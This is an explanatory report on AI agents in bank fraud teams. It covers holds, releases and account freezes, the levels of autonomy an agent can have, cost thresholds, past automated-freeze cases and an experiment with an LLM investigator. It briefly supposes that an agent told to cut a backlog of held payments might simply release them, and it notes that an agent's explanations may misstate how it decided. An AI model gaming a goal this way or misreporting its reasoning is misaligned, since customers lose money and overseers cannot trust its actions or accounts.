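# AI agents in bank fraud operations: managing the risk when they hold payments, release them and restrict accounts

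## What does a bank fraud team do, and what changes when its AI assistant can act?

Fraud operations are the staff and systems with which a bank reviews suspected fraud and decides what happens to the payment or the account. Some of the fraud is unauthorised: a criminal has the customer's card number or password and pays as if he were the customer. The rest consists of scams, in which the customer makes the payment herself because somebody has deceived her. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*, an article in the payments trade press, put unauthorised fraud at 71% of fraud incidents and losses, a figure from the outlet's own research arm. Fraud as a whole is "a key driver of operational losses" at American banks, according to the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is the federal agency that supervises US national banks.)

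Until recently, a fraud team's software either stopped payments automatically, using fixed rules and statistical scores, or displayed records for a human analyst to read. Banks have now added assistants built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. An assistant is a copilot when it works alongside the analyst, at first by summarising and drafting. It is an agent when it chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. Some of that software can hold or release a customer's money, and the resulting risk depends on where in the team's work the agent is used.

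### One card payment and one transfer

Suppose a bank customer has two suspicious payments on the same day. At ten past two in the morning, somebody enters her card number at an online electronics shop and orders goods for $640. The shop's request travels through the card network to her bank, which has perhaps a second or two to answer because a shopper is waiting at the checkout. That is too little time for an employee to review the payment. A statistical model compares it with her earlier ones and returns a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank's software also checks the payment against fixed rules that analysts wrote beforehand. One rule is to decline a first purchase above $500 at an electronics shop if it comes at night from a device the bank has never seen. The order meets these conditions, so the software declines it. In a sense, people made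 this decision weeks earlier, when they wrote the rule and chose the score above which the bank declines a payment.

The software also puts a hold on the card. A hold stops a payment, or the use of a card, for a limited time while the bank checks for fraud. When a customer pays by card, the bank usually refuses the purchase and holds the card, because the shop will not wait for the bank to finish checking. The same rule creates an alert, which is a payment or account that a rule or score has flagged for review.

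Next, someone has to ask the customer whether she made the purchase, and software can do that too. Commonwealth Bank (2025), Australia's biggest retail bank, announced it would offer customers a check inside its app for certain online card transactions. If our customer confirms the purchase, the hold can end within a minute and she can try again. If she denies it, the bank cancels the card and an analyst looks for other purchases by the same thief. If she is asleep, the hold stays on until morning.

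At three in the afternoon she opens her banking app and sends $4,800 to an account she has never paid before. A transfer like this is harder for the bank to reverse than a card purchase. Feedzai's *What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells fraud-detection software, contrasted real-time payments that clear in seconds with manual investigations that can take days. Once the money has gone, getting it back depends on the receiving bank and on how fast the criminal empties the account. The bank's software must again decide at once, but this time it can usefully hold the payment instead of approving or refusing it. The amount is unusual for her and the payee is new, so the score is high, and the software holds the transfer and raises an alert.

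The hold gives the bank hours instead of seconds to investigate. The time allowed depends on the country's payment law and the terms of the account. In the United Kingdom, for example, rules in force since October 2024 let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud delay an outgoing transfer for up to four business days. An analyst picks the alert from a queue, checks the login record, the device, the payee's history and the notes of earlier calls, and then phones the customer. She truthfully confirms that she made the transfer, but this does little to rule out a scam because scammers coach their victims on what to tell the bank.

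The analyst can now release the transfer, letting the held payment go through, refuse it, or escalate the case to a more senior person. Software made the first decision in this case and a person makes the last one, as is common for alerts on transfers. A bank can also let a hold end automatically when the customer confirms.

If the analyst finds that a stranger has taken over the customer's login, or that her account is receiving money from other victims, the bank may go beyond the single payment and impose an account restriction. This limits or blocks what she can do with the account, and can stop her paying rent or drawing her salary. Banks commonly leave the decision to a specialist or a supervisor, and unlike a card purchase, it has no natural deadline. Accounts that pass on stolen money are known as mule accounts, and the evidence against them can be very different from a payment record.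 *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a digital bank that compares the faces and backgrounds in customers' identity photographs to find people who control several such accounts. The comparison takes seconds and produces a risk alert.

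Each of these steps can go wrong in two ways. The bank can stop a legitimate payment (a wrongful hold, or false positive), or it can allow or release a fraudulent one (missed fraud, or a false negative). The two errors affect different people and cause very different amounts of harm, so a bank cannot judge a system by its total number of errors.

### Software has long refused payments without asking anyone

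None of the automatic steps above needs a language model. The volumes alone rule out human review of each payment. In Commonwealth Bank's *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences* (2026), the bank put its traffic at more than 20 million payments on an average day, and the signals that its fraud systems monitor at more than 80 million. It also sends customers over 40,000 warnings a day through its app, or about one for every 500 payments. (Those are messages to customers. They are different from the alerts that land in an analyst's queue.)

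An example from outside fraud at the same bank shows how software can handle most cases automatically and leave a smaller number of harder ones for people. Some people harass former partners by sending them one-cent payments with a threat in the description field. According to Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026), a model that detects coercive language has blocked more than a million abusive messages since 2020, while the system flags about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year, or around ten a day, for intervention.

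Fraud teams, too, handle the cases left over from automated screening. Feedzai, a supplier, described the alerts that reach a person as, by definition, those a machine could not resolve definitively, such as cases involving a coerced victim, a vulnerable customer or a new method of fraud. This slightly overstates what the software can do, since many alerts are routine cases in which a rule was too broad. Even so, a bank that uses an agent to review alerts is giving it the cases that older software could not clearly resolve.

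A rule is convenient because it refuses the same payment for the same reason every time, and an analyst can read that reason in one line. A scoring model is harder to read, but it also does only one thing, which is to calculate a number from other numbers. Neither can detect that information is missing from the file and then look for it.

### What a language-model agent adds

The FSB defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can independently plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of several tasks. Suppose the bank gives an agent the alert on the $4,800 transfer and tells it to investigate. The agent sends a request to the customer-records system for the customer's recent contacts with the bank. A request like this to another system, whether to read data or to carry out an action, is a tool call. The records include a chat message from that morning: "Your security team rang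 me about moving my money to a safe account. How do I raise my limit?"

The bank's security team did not make that call. Any experienced analyst would recognise the scam at once, but the fraud score probably did not reflect it, because typical scoring models use amounts, times, devices and payees, and seldom use written text. The clearest benefit of a language model is that it can read this text, which may be in a chat, a call note, a payment reference or a complaint the customer sent to a different department.

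The agent uses the message to choose its next step. It looks up the payee and finds that two other customers sent first payments to the same account this week. Nobody wrote a rule requiring it to check the payee after a message about a safe account. On another alert, it might start with the device and never open the chat. This freedom makes the agent useful on unfamiliar cases, but two runs on the same alert can take different routes, so the bank's tests may not cover every route the agent could take.

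The agent can then combine actions, whereas a typical rule ties one condition to one outcome. After a single investigation, an agent with the right tools could refuse the transfer, stop the customer from adding new payees until the next day, send her a warning about safe-account scams and raise alerts on the other two customers' payments. If it misreads the case, all of those actions will be wrong.

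Finally, the agent writes a paragraph explaining why the transfer looks like a scam, which is far easier for the analyst to use than a score of 91. But the model generates this explanation too, and it may not accurately describe how the model made its choice. The analyst still has to open the chat and check that the customer wrote what the agent reports.

An AI agent may interpret an instruction differently from a junior colleague. If it is told to reduce the backlog of held payments, for example, the quickest way to do so is to release them. In its June draft, the FSB advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It dropped that advice from its final guidance in October and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as Reuters reported in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

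An agent can change a payment only if the bank connects it to a tool that changes payments. Many of the tools in the example only read data, while others can place a hold, lift one or block an account. A careful bank puts a policy gate between the agent and theNE tools that make changes. The gate is ordinary software outside the language model that allows each requested action, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. The agent's ability to affect a customer therefore depends on its permissions at least as much as on the quality of the model. The OCC has made a similar point to its examiners. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

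The agent discussed here is the bank's own, and it works inside the bank's systems with permissions that the bank sets. It is different from the outside AI agents that customers use to read their accounts or make payments, in some cases by handing over their passwords. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, published by IBTimes UK, reports that Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and other US banks moved to block or restrict those outside agents in October 2026.

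### Four levels of authority

PYMNTS distinguished automation, which lets a bank do its work faster, from delegation, which requires the bank to decide which responsibilities to hand to software and under what conditions. The table shows the same held transfer, with the same chat message in the file, at four degrees of delegation.

| Level | What the agent does with the $4,800 transfer | Who changes the payment or account |
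| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | Collects the chat message, the login record and the payee's history, and writes a summary of the case | The analyst, who reads the summary and decides what to do |
| Recommends | Adds a proposal: refuse the transfer and block new payees for 24 hours | The analyst, who accepts or rejects the proposal and enters any action by hand |
| Acts after approval | Requests both actions through tool calls, which the policy gate keeps waiting until the analyst approves | The agent, once the analyst has approved |
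| Acts alone | Requests both actions, and the policy gate lets them through because they are within the agent's limits | The agent; the analyst may see the case afterwards or never |

The categories in the table overlap somewhat. An agent that only drafts already has some influence on the decision, because it selects the facts the analyst sees. If the summary had left out the chat message, the analyst would have seen a customer who confirmed her own payment on the phone, and might well have released it.

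When a bank lets its agent act after approval instead of only recommending, the agent gains a working connection to the system that moves money. The analyst sees little difference, because in both cases the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. But while the agent could only recommend, a bad proposal had no effect until an employee acted on it. Now the policy gate and the approval step must work every time, and a mistake in how the bank configured either one could let through an action that nobody approved.

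Whether a person can approve an agent's action first depends on how quickly the bank must decide. There is time for approval when the bank is already holding a transfer, but not when a card purchase needs an answer in a second or two. An agent that reads a chat history and makes half a dozen lookups will usually be too slow for the card purchase too. Rules and scores will therefore probably keep making the instant decisions, while the agent works on the cases that remain. It would mostly decide whether to release a held payment or keep holding it, and whether to restrict the account.

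A bank can give the same agent different levels of autonomy for different actions. The agent might extend a hold on its own, release a payment only after approval, and merely draft a recommendation on whether to close an account. A claim that a bank "uses agentic AI in fraud" is therefore almost uninformative unless the bank also names the action and the person, if any, who approves it.

The level of some activities, such as alert triage, is hard to tell from their names. If the agent sorts the queue and analysts still read every alert, it is recommending an order of work. If it closes the alerts it classifies as harmless, and closing an alert lifts the hold, it is releasing payments on its own.

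### What banks and suppliers had reported by late 2026

Bolster's *One Bank Cut Fraud Losses by 20% with Agentic AI*, a blog post from a company that sells protection against online impersonation, cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector were already using agentic AI. The OCC said in its spring report that larger banks were generally further ahead, but that banks were taking "a measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, mostly in specific uses with guardrails and a person accountable for the outcome. It had primarily seen banks use the technology for productivity and customer experience, and it described wider use in material financial decisions as something banks may consider. The survey and the OCC's description can both be right, because a bank counts as a user whether its agent drafts a memo or freezes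 an account.

Drafting is the most widely documented use of AI in fraud teams' work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reports that some medium and large institutions told authorities they use generative AI in financial-crime investigations to correlate information from several sources and write the investigative narrative. The institutions reported significant time savings. The FSB did not name them, and it did not describe the AI as having any power to act on payments.

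Suppliers claim slightly more. Feedzai says its agents gather evidence, triage alerts, draft reports and test detection rules, while "every decision that matters" stays with an accountable human. By this account, the company sells agents that draft and recommend, though Feedzai does not say whether triage includes closing alerts. Its post is also marketing, written in 2026 when suppliers have every reason to promise banks both speed and human control, and it includes no customer's results for either. PYMNTS described how an agent could assemble account histories, cross-reference customer records, summarise the findings and recommend next steps before a person gets involved, but did not name a bank that has such an agent. It also mentioned three young companies, Catena Labs, Primitive and Saris, that are building infrastructure for agents inside financial institutions.

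The most detailed public case from a named bank is Commonwealth Bank's. On 24 April 2026 the bank announced an agent that looks for emerging fraud patterns in payment data, assesses how severe they are and proposes new detection rules. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves the rules before they take effect. In-house staff built the system in three months, and it has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. For comparison, Feedzai claims that most institutions still update their rules monthly.

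On the scale above, this agent recommends if an employee installs the approved rule, and acts after approval if the agent installs it. The announcement leaves this unclear. More importantly, the approval is for a rule. The agent does not investigate our customer's transfer, but it might propose that the bank hold all transfers that fit a certain pattern. After a single approval, the bank's ordinary software would apply the rule to every matching payment. At 20 million payments a day, a rule that catches one payment in 100,000 stops 200 of them daily, with no person looking at any of them beforehand. "Human approval" accurately describes this arrangement, but it means something quite different here from an analyst approving each hold.

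Later accounts have overstated two figures from the case. One is the 80 million daily signals. The bank attributes these to its fraud protection systems as a whole, which the agent builds on, but Bolster says the agent itself analyses them.

The other is the fall in fraud losses. Commonwealth Bank wrote that its "fraud detection technology has played a role" in helping to reduce losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same half a year earlier. The bank did not mention the agent in that sentence. In June the FSB published a case study of an unnamed "large internationally active bank" whose details match Commonwealth Bank's, including the three months of development and the three quarters of card rules. According to the case study, the agent "helped reduce fraud losses by over 20%". Bolster then repeated the claim in a headline without the word "helped".

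It is unclear whether the agent contributed to the 20% fall in losses. Commonwealth Bank had already reported that fall on 6 February, more than two months before it announced the agent, and had given credit to the scam warnings in its app. The bank's financial year begins in July, so the half-year in question ended in December 2025, and the April announcement doesn't say when the agent started work. The agent may have contributed if it was running by autumn 2025, but not if the bank finished it early in 2026. Only the bank can settle this, and it would need to publish more than a start date. For instance, it could report card losses separately from transfer losses, since the rules it attributes to the agent are card rules, and compare the results with what the old rules would have caught. The FSB's case study does not independently confirm the agent's effect, because it contains no result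 that the bank had not already published. Neither account mentions wrongful holds, so even if the agent caused the whole fall, we would not know how many legitimate payments the new rules had stopped.

None of these banks, suppliers or authorities describes a named bank at the fourth level, where a language-model agent holds payments, releases them or restricts accounts on its own. This is weak evidence that no such agent exists. Banks publish little about their fraud controls, partly because criminals also read what they publish, and a handful of public descriptions cannot represent the whole industry.

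In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of artificial intelligence, which it now calls "super intelligence". A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and "systems that release fraud holds" among the higher-consequence uses that may get closer attention. The spring report had mainly covered productivity tools. The summary mentions no bank that lets an agent release a hold, so the OCC may be anticipating the practice rather than responding to it. But it evidently thought the practice likely enough to prepare its examiners for it.

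## What does a wrong hold, release or restriction cost?

A bank can change any of its fraud decisions within minutes, but it often cannot undo the result. Suppose the agent releases our customer's $4,800 transfer and an analyst spots the mistake an hour later. By then the money has probably gone, and the loss is usually permanent. The loss is roughly limited to the amount of the payment, unless the scammer persuades her to send more.

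A wrongful hold does more harm the longer it lasts. If the $4,800 was really a deposit for a builder and the bank lifts the hold after an hour, the customer has lost a little time. If it was her rent and the hold lasts four days, she still owes the landlord's late fee after the bank lifts it. The harm also depends on what the payment was for, which a fraud score does not measure.

A wrongful account restriction is usually worse than a wrongful hold because it can stop all of a customer's payments, and each bill that falls due adds to the harm. That harm can exceed the account balance, since a person can lose a flat because the bank locked up $900. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a case in which Revolut suspended the account of a homebuyer's wife in Oxfordshire for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". The couple could not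 reach their £37,000 house deposit and risked a delay in completing the purchase.

| Mistake | Who suffers | How fast | What reversing the decision repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a fraudulent transfer | The customer, or the bank if it refunds her | Seconds | Very little, because the money has usually gone |
| Holding a legitimate payment | The customer and whoever was waiting for the money | Hours or days, depending on the deadline | The payment goes through, but a missed deadline stays missed |
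| Restricting an honest customer's account | The customer, her household and the people she owes | From the first bill or shopping trip, and worse each day | She can use her money again, but the late fees and missed payments remain |

Never restricting accounts also leads to losses, because criminals can use a mule account that the bank leaves open to collect money from more victims.

### When is a hold worth its cost?

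For a single payment, the bank can weigh the two possible errors with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, A the loss if the bank releases a fraud, and F the cost of holding a legitimate payment. Releasing the payment has an expected cost of p × A, because the loss occurs only if the payment is fraudulent. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the hold does harm only if the payment is legitimate. The bank should hold when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (A + F) > F, so the rule is:

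hold when p > F / (A + F)

Suppose F is £40, to cover the bank's phone call and the customer's time and trouble. For a payment of £2,000, the threshold is 40 / 2,040, or about 2%, so the bank should hold the payment even when the odds are 30 to 1 that it is legitimate. For a payment of £50, the threshold is 40 / 90, or about 44%, so the bank should let it through unless fraud is almost as likely as not.

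A loss of £2,000 is realistic for a British scam. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 185,733 cases in 2024 in which criminals tricked customers into sending money. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* reports that the criminals stole £450.7 million, or about £2,400 a case. F is much harder to estimate. The table also gives thresholds for a hold that costs £500, perhaps because the customer misses her rent.

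| Loss if the bank releases a fraud (A) | Threshold when a wrongful hold costs £40 | Threshold when it costs £500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | 44% | 91% |
| £2,000 | 2% | 20% |
| £10,000 | 0.4% | 5% |

If fraud has a probability of 10%, then, the bank should hold a £2,000 payment when the delay is a nuisance and release it when the delay would cost the customer £500. This is an argument for using an agent, which might find the word "rent" in a payment reference or a chat. (Scammers can of course write "rent" too.)

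The formula assumes that a hold always stops the fraud, but a victim coached by the fraudster may insist on paying. If only half of the holds on scam payments prevent the loss, the bank should count half of A, which raises the threshold for a £2,000 payment to almost 4%. The formula also requires an accurate probability, and a fraud score of 91 does not by itself mean a 91% chance of fraud. If the bank gives a group of payments a 2% probability of fraud, about two in a hundred of them must turn out to be fraudulent.

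The threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. Eastern Eye put compensation to the British victims at £267.1 million, or 59% of the amount stolen, but refunds only move the loss from the customer to the banks. A bank that must refund its customer, and that counts a wrongful hold as just a £5 phone call, will calculate a threshold of 0.25% for a £2,000 payment. It will then hold far too many payments, because it has left out the customer's share of F. A bank that can refuse the refund has the opposite incentive, to give too little weight to A. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, found that the digital bank Monzo had decided wrongly in 34% of the 3,372 fraud complaints about it, according to Eastern Eye.

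### One million payments

In this illustrative example, a bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud score flags 800 of the fraudulent payments and misses 200. It also flags 4,995 (0.5%) of the 999,000 legitimate payments. The bank holds every flagged payment, so the fraud team has 5,795 alerts, of which about 14% are fraud.

Six out of seven holds are therefore wrongful. If A is £2,000 and F is £40, the bank is still right to place the holds, because 14% of the held payments are fraudulent, far above the 2% threshold. But at £40 each, the wrongful holds cost about £200,000.

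Suppose the bank now lets an agent review the alerts and release the payments it judges legitimate. If the agent releases 95% of the wrongly held payments, quickly enough to avoid the full £40 cost of each hold, the bank saves 4,745 × £40, or about £190,000. Each fraud the agent releases by mistake costs £2,000, so 95 such mistakes, about 12% of the 800 frauds that the score had caught, would cancel the saving.

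At that point the agent has decided 94% of the alerts correctly but saved the bank nothing, even before running costs. Holding every payment would have cost the same, although it would have been correct for only 14% of the alerts. A supplier's claim of "94% accuracy" is therefore little help in deciding whether to let an agent release payments. To break even with these costs and this mix of alerts, the agent must be at least eight times as likely to release a legitimate payment as a fraudulent one.

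The agent also cannot stop the 200 frauds that the score missed, because it receives only the alerts, and any fraudulent payment it releases adds to them. But if it ends most wrongful holds within minutes, each one does less harm, so the bank might be able to flag more payments and catch some of those 200.

Staying below 12% may be harder than a test suggests because fraudsters, unlike most honest customers, adapt to the agent. Suppose the agent releases 5% of the caught frauds in testing. Those 40 frauds cost £80,000 and leave the bank £110,000 ahead. Suppose also that most of the 40 had a payment reference resembling a builder's invoice. Criminals can discover this without access to the agent, because they can find out which transfers arrive. They will then send more payments that look like builders' invoices. If the unchanged agent now releases 15% of the caught frauds, it lets through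 120 at a cost of £240,000, and the bank is £50,000 behind.

Criminals may also make more attempts, because they repeat a method that works. The bank will learn of the problem only as victims report their losses, which can take days or weeks. Human analysts have the same weakness, but thirty analysts probably disagree often enough to make the pattern harder for criminals to find.

The £40 average can also mislead the bank. Suppose 99% of the wrongful holds cost £10 each, while the other 1% cost £3,000 each because the customer loses a house purchase or misses a rent payment. The average is still £40, but 50 customers bear three quarters of the total cost. If the agent clears the easy cases and leaves those 50 on hold, it can report clearing 95% of the wrongful holds, but it saves only about £47,000, not the £190,000 the average would suggest. Releasing 24 frauds, or 3% of those caught, would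 cancel out that saving.

I expect something like this to happen in practice, since people often make their most important payments in circumstances that look suspicious. For example, someone buying a house sends a very large sum to a solicitor she has never paid before. An agent that releases only payments with a familiar pattern will leave hers on hold.

### Two banks that froze accounts automatically

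The best-documented cases of automated freezing are older than language-model agents. In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid cards. Thieves stole money from many of the cards. Other criminals had obtained benefits in false names, and some then falsely reported thefts to collect more. When a cardholder reported a payment she had not made, the bank's investigation could include comparing the payment's location with her home, checking footage from the cash machine and contacting her.

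These reports surged over the summer. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) against it from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that enforces consumer-finance law. The filter compared each report with three indicators. If any matched, the bank rejected the claim without further investigation and froze the account. A customer who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money and be unable to use the rest, and her account could not accept new benefit payments.

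The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would catch honest customers. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud properly would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". Unmanageable volume is also a reason for banks to hand their alerts to agents now.

By June 2021 the bank had rejected about 188,000 reports using the filter alone, and the CFPB classed the customers who made them as wrongly denied. The bank had also applied the filter to more than 11,000 older claims from Californians that it had already investigated and paid, and had taken the money back. Customers with frozen accounts went weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

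Part of the harm came from how hard it was to end a freeze. In California, the bank's letters rejecting the claims did not mention that it had frozen the account. The bank generally told customers to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. Until March 2021, the bank made an exception only for customers whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

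The bank then kept the filter but blocked the customer's card instead of freezing her account. If the filter was wrong about her, she could remove the block by proving her identity directly to the bank. This reduced F in the formula without changing the bank's ability to detect fraud.

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC (2022) separately fined it $125 million. The CFPB's press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, estimated that customers would also receive hundreds of millions of dollars in redress. Bank of America settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The fines alone come to about $1,200 for each wrongly denied report. The comparison is loose because the regulators were also punishing other failures, such as late investigations, but it still suggests that £40 is far too low for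 a freeze that lasts weeks.

Unlike Bank of America's filter, which acted without any human review, Wells Fargo's software flagged accounts "for employee review", but the bank still froze the accounts of more than a million customers. From at least 2011 until October 2016, the software picked out accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, when the bank believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it usually froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

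The CFPB's press release attributed the freezes to "a faulty automated filter's determination", which makes them sound fully automatic. The order is a better guide to how the freezes worked, and it mentions employees, but not how carefully they checked. Neither document gives the number of customers with frozen accounts who had received a genuine deposit. The CFPB objected mainly to the bank freezing whole accounts. The bank could often have held only the suspect deposit and left the customer the rest of her money, and the order required it to use such lesser measures where they were reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

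Wells Fargo agreed to pay these customers over $160 million, or roughly $160 each. This is one of the few public figures for the cost of a freeze, though it measures what the bank paid and not what the customers lost. The $1.7 billion penalty in the same case also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees, so it doesn't show the cost of the freezes alone. Wells Fargo, too, neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order ended in January 2025 (Wells Fargo, 2025).

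### Who gets frozen?

Most public figures on frozen accounts are counts of complaints. In 2024 the Federal Reserve investigated and closed 8,355 complaints about the banks it supervises. Restricted or blocked accounts were the most common subject, with 3,114 complaints, or 37%, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *2024 Aggregate Consumer Complaint Data for Federal Reserve–Supervised Institutions*. Fraud and forgery came next, with 16%. Some customers alleged that their bank had blocked their accounts because they reported identity theft or an unauthorised payment. Many Bank of America customers lost access to their benefits for the same reason.

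Fewer than 1% of the Federal Reserve's investigations, across all subjects, found a violation or a bank error. A bank can follow every rule and still freeze the account of somebody who has done nothing wrong, so this low rate does not show that the banks were right about the other customers. Nor does a complaint prove that the customer was honest. The figures show that blocked accounts cause a lot of trouble, but they cannot be used to calculate how often holds are wrongful.

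British figures are less helpful. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reported 32,900 complaints about current accounts in the year to March 2026, of which 18,900 concerned fraud and scams. The ombudsman reported another 8,900 for April to June 2026, roughly half of them about fraud and scams. Neither announcement gives a separate figure for frozen accounts. The nearest published figure is for account closures. City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year* reported that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints linked to closures in 2023/24, up 44% in a year, and upheld 36% of such complaints. A bank that sets its thresholds by statistics like these will know much more about the harm from missed fraud than about the harm from freezing honest customers' accounts.

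Some customers with frozen accounts also struggle to complain at all. In 2024 the CFPB found that some institutions had not told customers about a freeze or how to end it. Some had even blocked calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts, according to PaymentsJournal's *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB*. The bureau called the way some institutions communicated about freezes unfair, according to Regulatory Report (2024). A lack of explanation was also a theme in hundreds of complaints about closed accounts in a Senate Banking Committee analysis. Press coverage can reveal cases that official counts miss, but it cannot establish who was right. Knowles (2026) followed up a report on one locked account in *After Lombard man says Chase froze over $40K of his money*, and more Chase customers then said that the bank had frozen their money without cause.

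The clearest evidence suggests that people who live on benefits or wages paid onto a card suffer most. In the Federal Reserve's figures, nearly two thirds of prepaid-card complaints were about blocked accounts, compared with under half of deposit-account complaints. Several customers described significant hardship when a long block kept them from their wages or benefits. Bank of America was not the only bank to freeze benefit cards. In December 2023 the CFPB alleged that a Minneapolis-based bank had frozen the accounts of "tens of thousands" of unemployment claimants after widening its criteria in the summer of 2020, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*. This bank also settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

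It is less clear whether banks wrongly freeze payments and accounts more often for some ethnic groups or nationalities than for others. The Federal Reserve's article sorts complaints by product and subject, so it doesn't show this. Such a difference could plausibly arise even if the software never uses nationality. A recent immigrant may have a short payment history, send money abroad and share an address or a device with several other people. Software trained on past fraud may score each of these as a sign of fraud. To find out, a bank would have to compare the share of legitimate payments and accounts that it had frozen in each group.

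Even if error rates were the same for all customers, the same error could harm some more than others. A four-day hold may only inconvenience a customer with savings but cause one without savings to miss a rent payment. The poorer customer's F is therefore higher, but so is her A, because losing £2,000 to a scammer would also hurt her more. Holding fewer of her payments, as her higher F alone would seem to favour, could therefore leave her worse off. Checking her payment sooner reduces the harm from the hold without exposing her to more fraud.

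## Does an AI investigator decide better than the fraud score it starts from?

In the earlier example of one million payments, the bank lost money by using an agent to investigate alerts unless the agent was at least eight times as likely to release a legitimate payment as a fraudulent one. Few published experiments test whether an agent can sort payments that well, and their results conflict.

Three claims about these agents are easy to confuse: that they save analysts time, that they explain cases well, and that they decide better than the fraud score alone. A bank needs proof of better decisions if it wants the agent to release payments, but not if it only wants summaries.

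### How the agent works

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a simple investigating agent and described it in enough detail to follow step by step. The agent receives only a case number and must request everything else through four tools:

- the details of the transaction;
- the fraud score, with the five features that did most to raise or lower it;
- the links of the two accounts, such as how many different senders have paid the recipient;
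- a comparison with past transactions whose outcome is known, which gives the distance to the two most similar frauds and the two most similar legitimate transactions.

In each round, the language model reads the evidence it has so far and may request more. Sharma allowed up to eight rounds and told the agent to consult at least two kinds of evidence. To finish, the agent must call a verdict tool with one of three answers (fraud, not fraud or escalate) and a written reason that cites the evidence. The system stores every request and result, so a reviewer can retrace the case.

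The agent made little use of its freedom to choose. In all 60 investigations it called the four tools in the same order.

### Sixty uncertain cases

Sharma tested the agent on PaySim, a synthetic dataset of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent. A conventional statistical model gave each transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1. Sharma drew 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate transactions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where the score is least conclusive. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Sharma compared it with a simple rule that classifies a transaction as fraudulent if its score is at least 0.5.

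The simple rule was right in 43 cases and the agent in 39. They disagreed on eight cases. The agent corrected the rule's error in two of these and replaced a correct decision with a wrong one in the other six.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score right | 37 | 6 |
| Score wrong | 2 | 15 |

In all eight disagreements, the score indicated fraud and the agent answered "not fraud". If the agent had been able to act on its answers, it would have released six fraudulent payments and two legitimate ones.

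That is far from the eight-to-one ratio. The score was right in 43 of 60 cases, half of them fraud, so it must have flagged 13 more frauds than legitimate transactions. In the best case for the agent, the score flagged 15 frauds and only the two legitimate transactions that the agent released. The agent would then have released 100% of the flagged legitimate transactions and 40% of the flagged frauds, a ratio of 2.5 to one. The ratio is worse if the score flagged more legitimate transactions.

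With only eight disagreements, though, the experiment doesn't establish that the agent was worse than the score. If the agent's changes were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen by chance 29% of the time. The experiment does show fairly clearly how the agent went wrong, because the same thing happened in every disagreement.

One case was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70, larger than most of its type. The receiving account had started with a balance of zero and had taken money from nine different senders. In its written reason, the agent called the score of 0.677 "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It still decided on "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate transaction was closer (a distance of 0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072). The agent also cited a closer legitimate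 match in the other seven disagreements, although Sharma had instructed it to treat the score as the strongest single signal.

The agent never escalated a case, even though Sharma had picked these cases because they were uncertain. Sharma therefore devised a rule afterwards that sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, including the withdrawal, and the agent was wrong in both.

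Even with this rule, the agent did slightly worse than the score alone. It was right in 39 of the remaining 58 cases (67%), while the score would have been right in 41. The two disagreed in six of those cases, and the agent was wrong in four of the six. The bank could instead send all eight disagreements to a person, but then the agent's remaining decisions would all match the score's, and the person would mostly be correcting the agent's mistakes. No rule based on disagreement can find the 15 cases in which the agent and the score were both wrong. Sharma also tested the rule on the cases that had inspired it, and called it exploratory for that reason.

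### A score of 0.5 is not a 50% chance

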